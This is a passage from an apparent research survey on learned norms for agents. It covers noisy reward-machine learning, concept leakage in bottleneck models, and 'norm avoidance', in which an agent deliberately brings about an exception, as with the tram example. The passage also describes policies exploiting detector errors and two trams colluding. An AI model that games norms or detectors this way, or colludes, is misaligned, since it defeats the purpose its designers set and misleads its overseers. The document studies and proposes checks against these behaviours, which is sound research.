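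Parac and colleagues' remedy, Prob-IRM, represents each event in a trace by a probability. It draws ten possible versions of the trace, deciding at random whether each event occurred, and gives more weight to versions that come up often. ILASP then searches for the machine with the lowest sum of its length and the weights of the traces it gets wrong. When the agent acts, it keeps a probability for every state of the machine instead of assuming that the machine is in one particular state.

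The experiments used sensors whose detections were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time, and most added noise only to the first event the task needed. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' method solved three office-errand tasks with perfect sensors but did much worse with noisy ones. Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with a correct handwritten machine, except at 80% on the hardest errand, visiting four places in order. In a separate test at 80%, performance held up for sequences of three places, fell slightly at four and collapsed at five, because the chance of recording a successful sequence without errors falls exponentially with its length.

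With noise on all the sensors, the learned machine did better than the handwritten one on the coffee errand. With the handwritten machine, false alarms gradually raised the estimated probability that the task was finished, which ended attempts early. The learned machine slowed this buildup. So the machine that works best with a faulty detector may not be the one that represents the norm correctly. A designer reading it would have to work out which parts represent the norm and which compensate for the sensor.

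The weights can also make the learner discard real cases. In one worked example, reaching either A or B counts as success, but the penalty is 5 for ignoring the traces that reach B and 6 for adding an edge to cover them. The learner therefore accepts only A, then switches to only B when new traces shift the weights. Parac and colleagues think endless switching is unlikely in practice. They also note that repeated readings of the same cell count as independent evidence. An agent that pushes against a wall for two more steps raises its probability of having coffee from 65% to 96% without learning anything new, though this made little difference in their experiments.

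### Names that no longer describe the rule

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first scores a list of named concepts and then bases its decision on those scores alone. The scores are usually fractions, and a fraction can carry information other than whether the concept is present, which researchers call concept leakage. The model's hypothesis language can therefore be less strict than the list of concepts suggests.

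Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, gave a network two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and asked it to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They removed all the fours and fives from the data, so the true answer to both questions was always no. A decision based on the concepts should then have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. They had trained the concept scores before the network saw the task, so training on the task can't have added information about odd and even to the scores. The scores varied with the shape of the digit even when the answer was no. The "four" score roughly followed the main direction in which the images differ, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

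Another of their experiments resembles the deletion of `consented`. Each case has three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the correct answer is yes if at least two hold. The network's list contains only two of the concepts. The answer is yes if both hold and no if neither does. If only one holds, which happens half the time, the answer depends on the missing concept. The best possible AUC (the chance of ranking a random yes case above a random no case, with ties counting half) from these two concepts alone is therefore 1 − ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.875. A network trained on the concepts and the task together reached 0.999, because it had encoded the missing concept in the scores of the other two.

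So leaving a concept off the list doesn't exclude norms that depend on it, whereas deleting a predicate in ILP does. If a designer withheld ethnicity from a hiring model, the scores for "experience" and "education" could still contain information about it. In tests by Mahinpei and colleagues, neither adding a spare, unnamed score nor training the scores to be uncorrelated kept the named scores free of information about other concepts.

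Rounding the scores to yes or no restricts the model much more effectively. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) shuffled the concept labels between images, so that they no longer described the images, and retrained several models to recognise 100 kinds of object. A model with continuous scores for 892 concepts was still 65.3% accurate, about the same as with the real labels. Two models with yes-or-no concepts fell to 1%, which is chance. In Park's main comparison, rounding lowered an ordinary model's accuracy by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points on three image datasets. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a surprising amount about an image, so rounding isn't a complete guarantee.

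A strict bottleneck loses far more accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained models to identify bird species from only 22 concepts. A strict model was right 47.6% of the time, while one with 500 extra unnamed values was right 73.3% of the time and scored the named concepts about as well. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is therefore necessary, and can be benign if the leaked information is kept separate from the scores for the named concepts. This argument works well for identifying birds but poorly for a norm from which the designer has deliberately excluded something, because the extra accuracy may come from the excluded information.

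Leakage also makes human corrections less reliable. Suppose a network wrongly scores consent as absent, but a leaked value offsets the mistake and the decision comes out right. If a person corrects the score but the leaked value stays the same, the decision may be wrong. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that such corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage hold almost exactly. Training the network with a penalty for decisions that get worse after a further correction reduced the problem substantially but didn't eliminate it.

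Designers can easily miss leakage because it doesn't directly affect performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes. A low leakage score also doesn't prove that a bottleneck works as intended. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs scored almost zero only because it makes its decision from the image instead of its concepts.

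Laguna and colleagues built a reward model from ten named attributes. They used continuous scores and trained them together with the preferences, so the scores could leak in the same way. They didn't test for this. If the "honesty" score partly encoded length, a designer who set the weight on verbosity to zero would still reward long answers.

### Triggering the exception

Accurate predicates with clean scores still leave the policy free to change the facts that the norm depends on. Suppose a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule:

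```
forbidden(A) :- speeds(A), not late.
```

The tram earns more by carrying more passengers. It can wait at a stop until it is late, pick up extra people, and then speed to the next stop without violating the norm. This example comes from Alcaraz's (2026) doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, which calls such behaviour norm avoidance. The agent formally complies with the norm but defeats its purpose, for instance by deliberately bringing about an exception.

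In Alcaraz's definition, a norm is defeated when an exception to it applies. Acting against a defeated norm is avoidance unless the agent has one of two excuses:

- Something outside the agent's control defeated the norm, and the agent had no fully compliant way to reach its goal.
- The agent defeated the norm on a compliant path to one of its goals, and no compliant path would have left the norm in force.

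The formal wording seems to require both excuses, but either one is enough in Alcaraz's explanation and test cases. An agent is responsible for defeating a norm if it chose an action that made the defeat more likely than another available action would have.

With invented rewards, the tram's options look like this:

| Option | Violations | Speeding under an exception the tram caused | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
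| Leave on time, keep to the limit | 0 | no | 20 |
| Leave on time, speed anyway | 1 | no | 22 |
| Wait until late, then speed | 0 | yes | 30 |

An agent that first minimises violations and then maximises reward will wait and speed. Alcaraz's simplest remedy, Lex, ranks the third column between the other two, so the agent leaves on time. Lex-C also prefers a fully compliant route to a goal over one that relies on an exception. Lex-O also allows exceptions that the agent triggers while pursuing another legitimate goal.

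Alcaraz compared them in six small deterministic settings. The settings differ in whether the agent or something else triggers the exception, whether a compliant route exists, and whether a second goal gives the agent a legitimate reason to trigger the exception.

| Method | Settings with correct behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximise reward only | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | 5 of 6 |
| Lex-O | 6 of 6 |

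In the setting that separates Lex-C from Lex-O, the right behaviour is partly a matter of opinion. A household shares energy with its neighbours, which leaves it short and so entitles it to buy more from the national grid. Alcaraz thinks it should be free to buy, and suggests Lex-C for anyone who disagrees. The methods satisfied the definition in settings built to match it, but the only baseline ignored the norm, so the results don't show how much the methods improve on an ordinary norm-following agent.

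If the norm were "never speed", being late wouldn't permit speeding, so the tram would gain nothing by waiting until it was late. When the language can state exceptions, as Corapi and colleagues' language does for VIPs, a policy can gain by bringing about the condition for an exception. The VIP exception is safe only if members can't make themselves VIPs. Other conditions carry a similar risk. For example, a robot that needs consent could pressure someone into giving it.

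Removing exceptions also causes problems. A car that may never drive on the pavement will stay stuck at a completely blocked road, or in the way of a fire engine. A designer could instead let a tram speed only when it is "late through no fault of its own", but the language then needs a predicate for fault, and a detector has to judge it. Fault is also hard to assign when agents cooperate. Two trams could delay each other and then both speed, a kind of collusion that Alcaraz's methods don't cover.

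Learning the exceptions from data probably won't supply that predicate. Alcaraz's thesis also reviews ways of extracting norms from data and develops a method for extracting their exceptions. In records of ordinary service, nearly all late trams would be late by accident, so plain `late` would fit the records as well as the narrower condition does, and a learner that prefers short rules would choose it.

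### What to check besides the norm

A designer who reads a norm learns what the system may do if every predicate is accurate and keeps its ordinary meaning. To use the norm as evidence of safe behaviour, the designer must also test the detector and the policy after training. A detector's error rate on ordinary cases can be far lower than its error rate on the trained policy's behaviour, because training rewards the policy for finding cases that the detector gets wrong, as it did with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak verifier.

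Park's shuffling test takes little effort and can show whether a decision depends on its named concepts. To check for norm avoidance, a designer can count how often each exception applies before and after training. If trams were late on 3% of trips before training and 30% afterwards, the policy may well be causing the delays, even if no violations are recorded. If speeding is never worth the risk, the designer can fit the governor, which holds the tram to the limit even when the detector is wrong or the exception applies.
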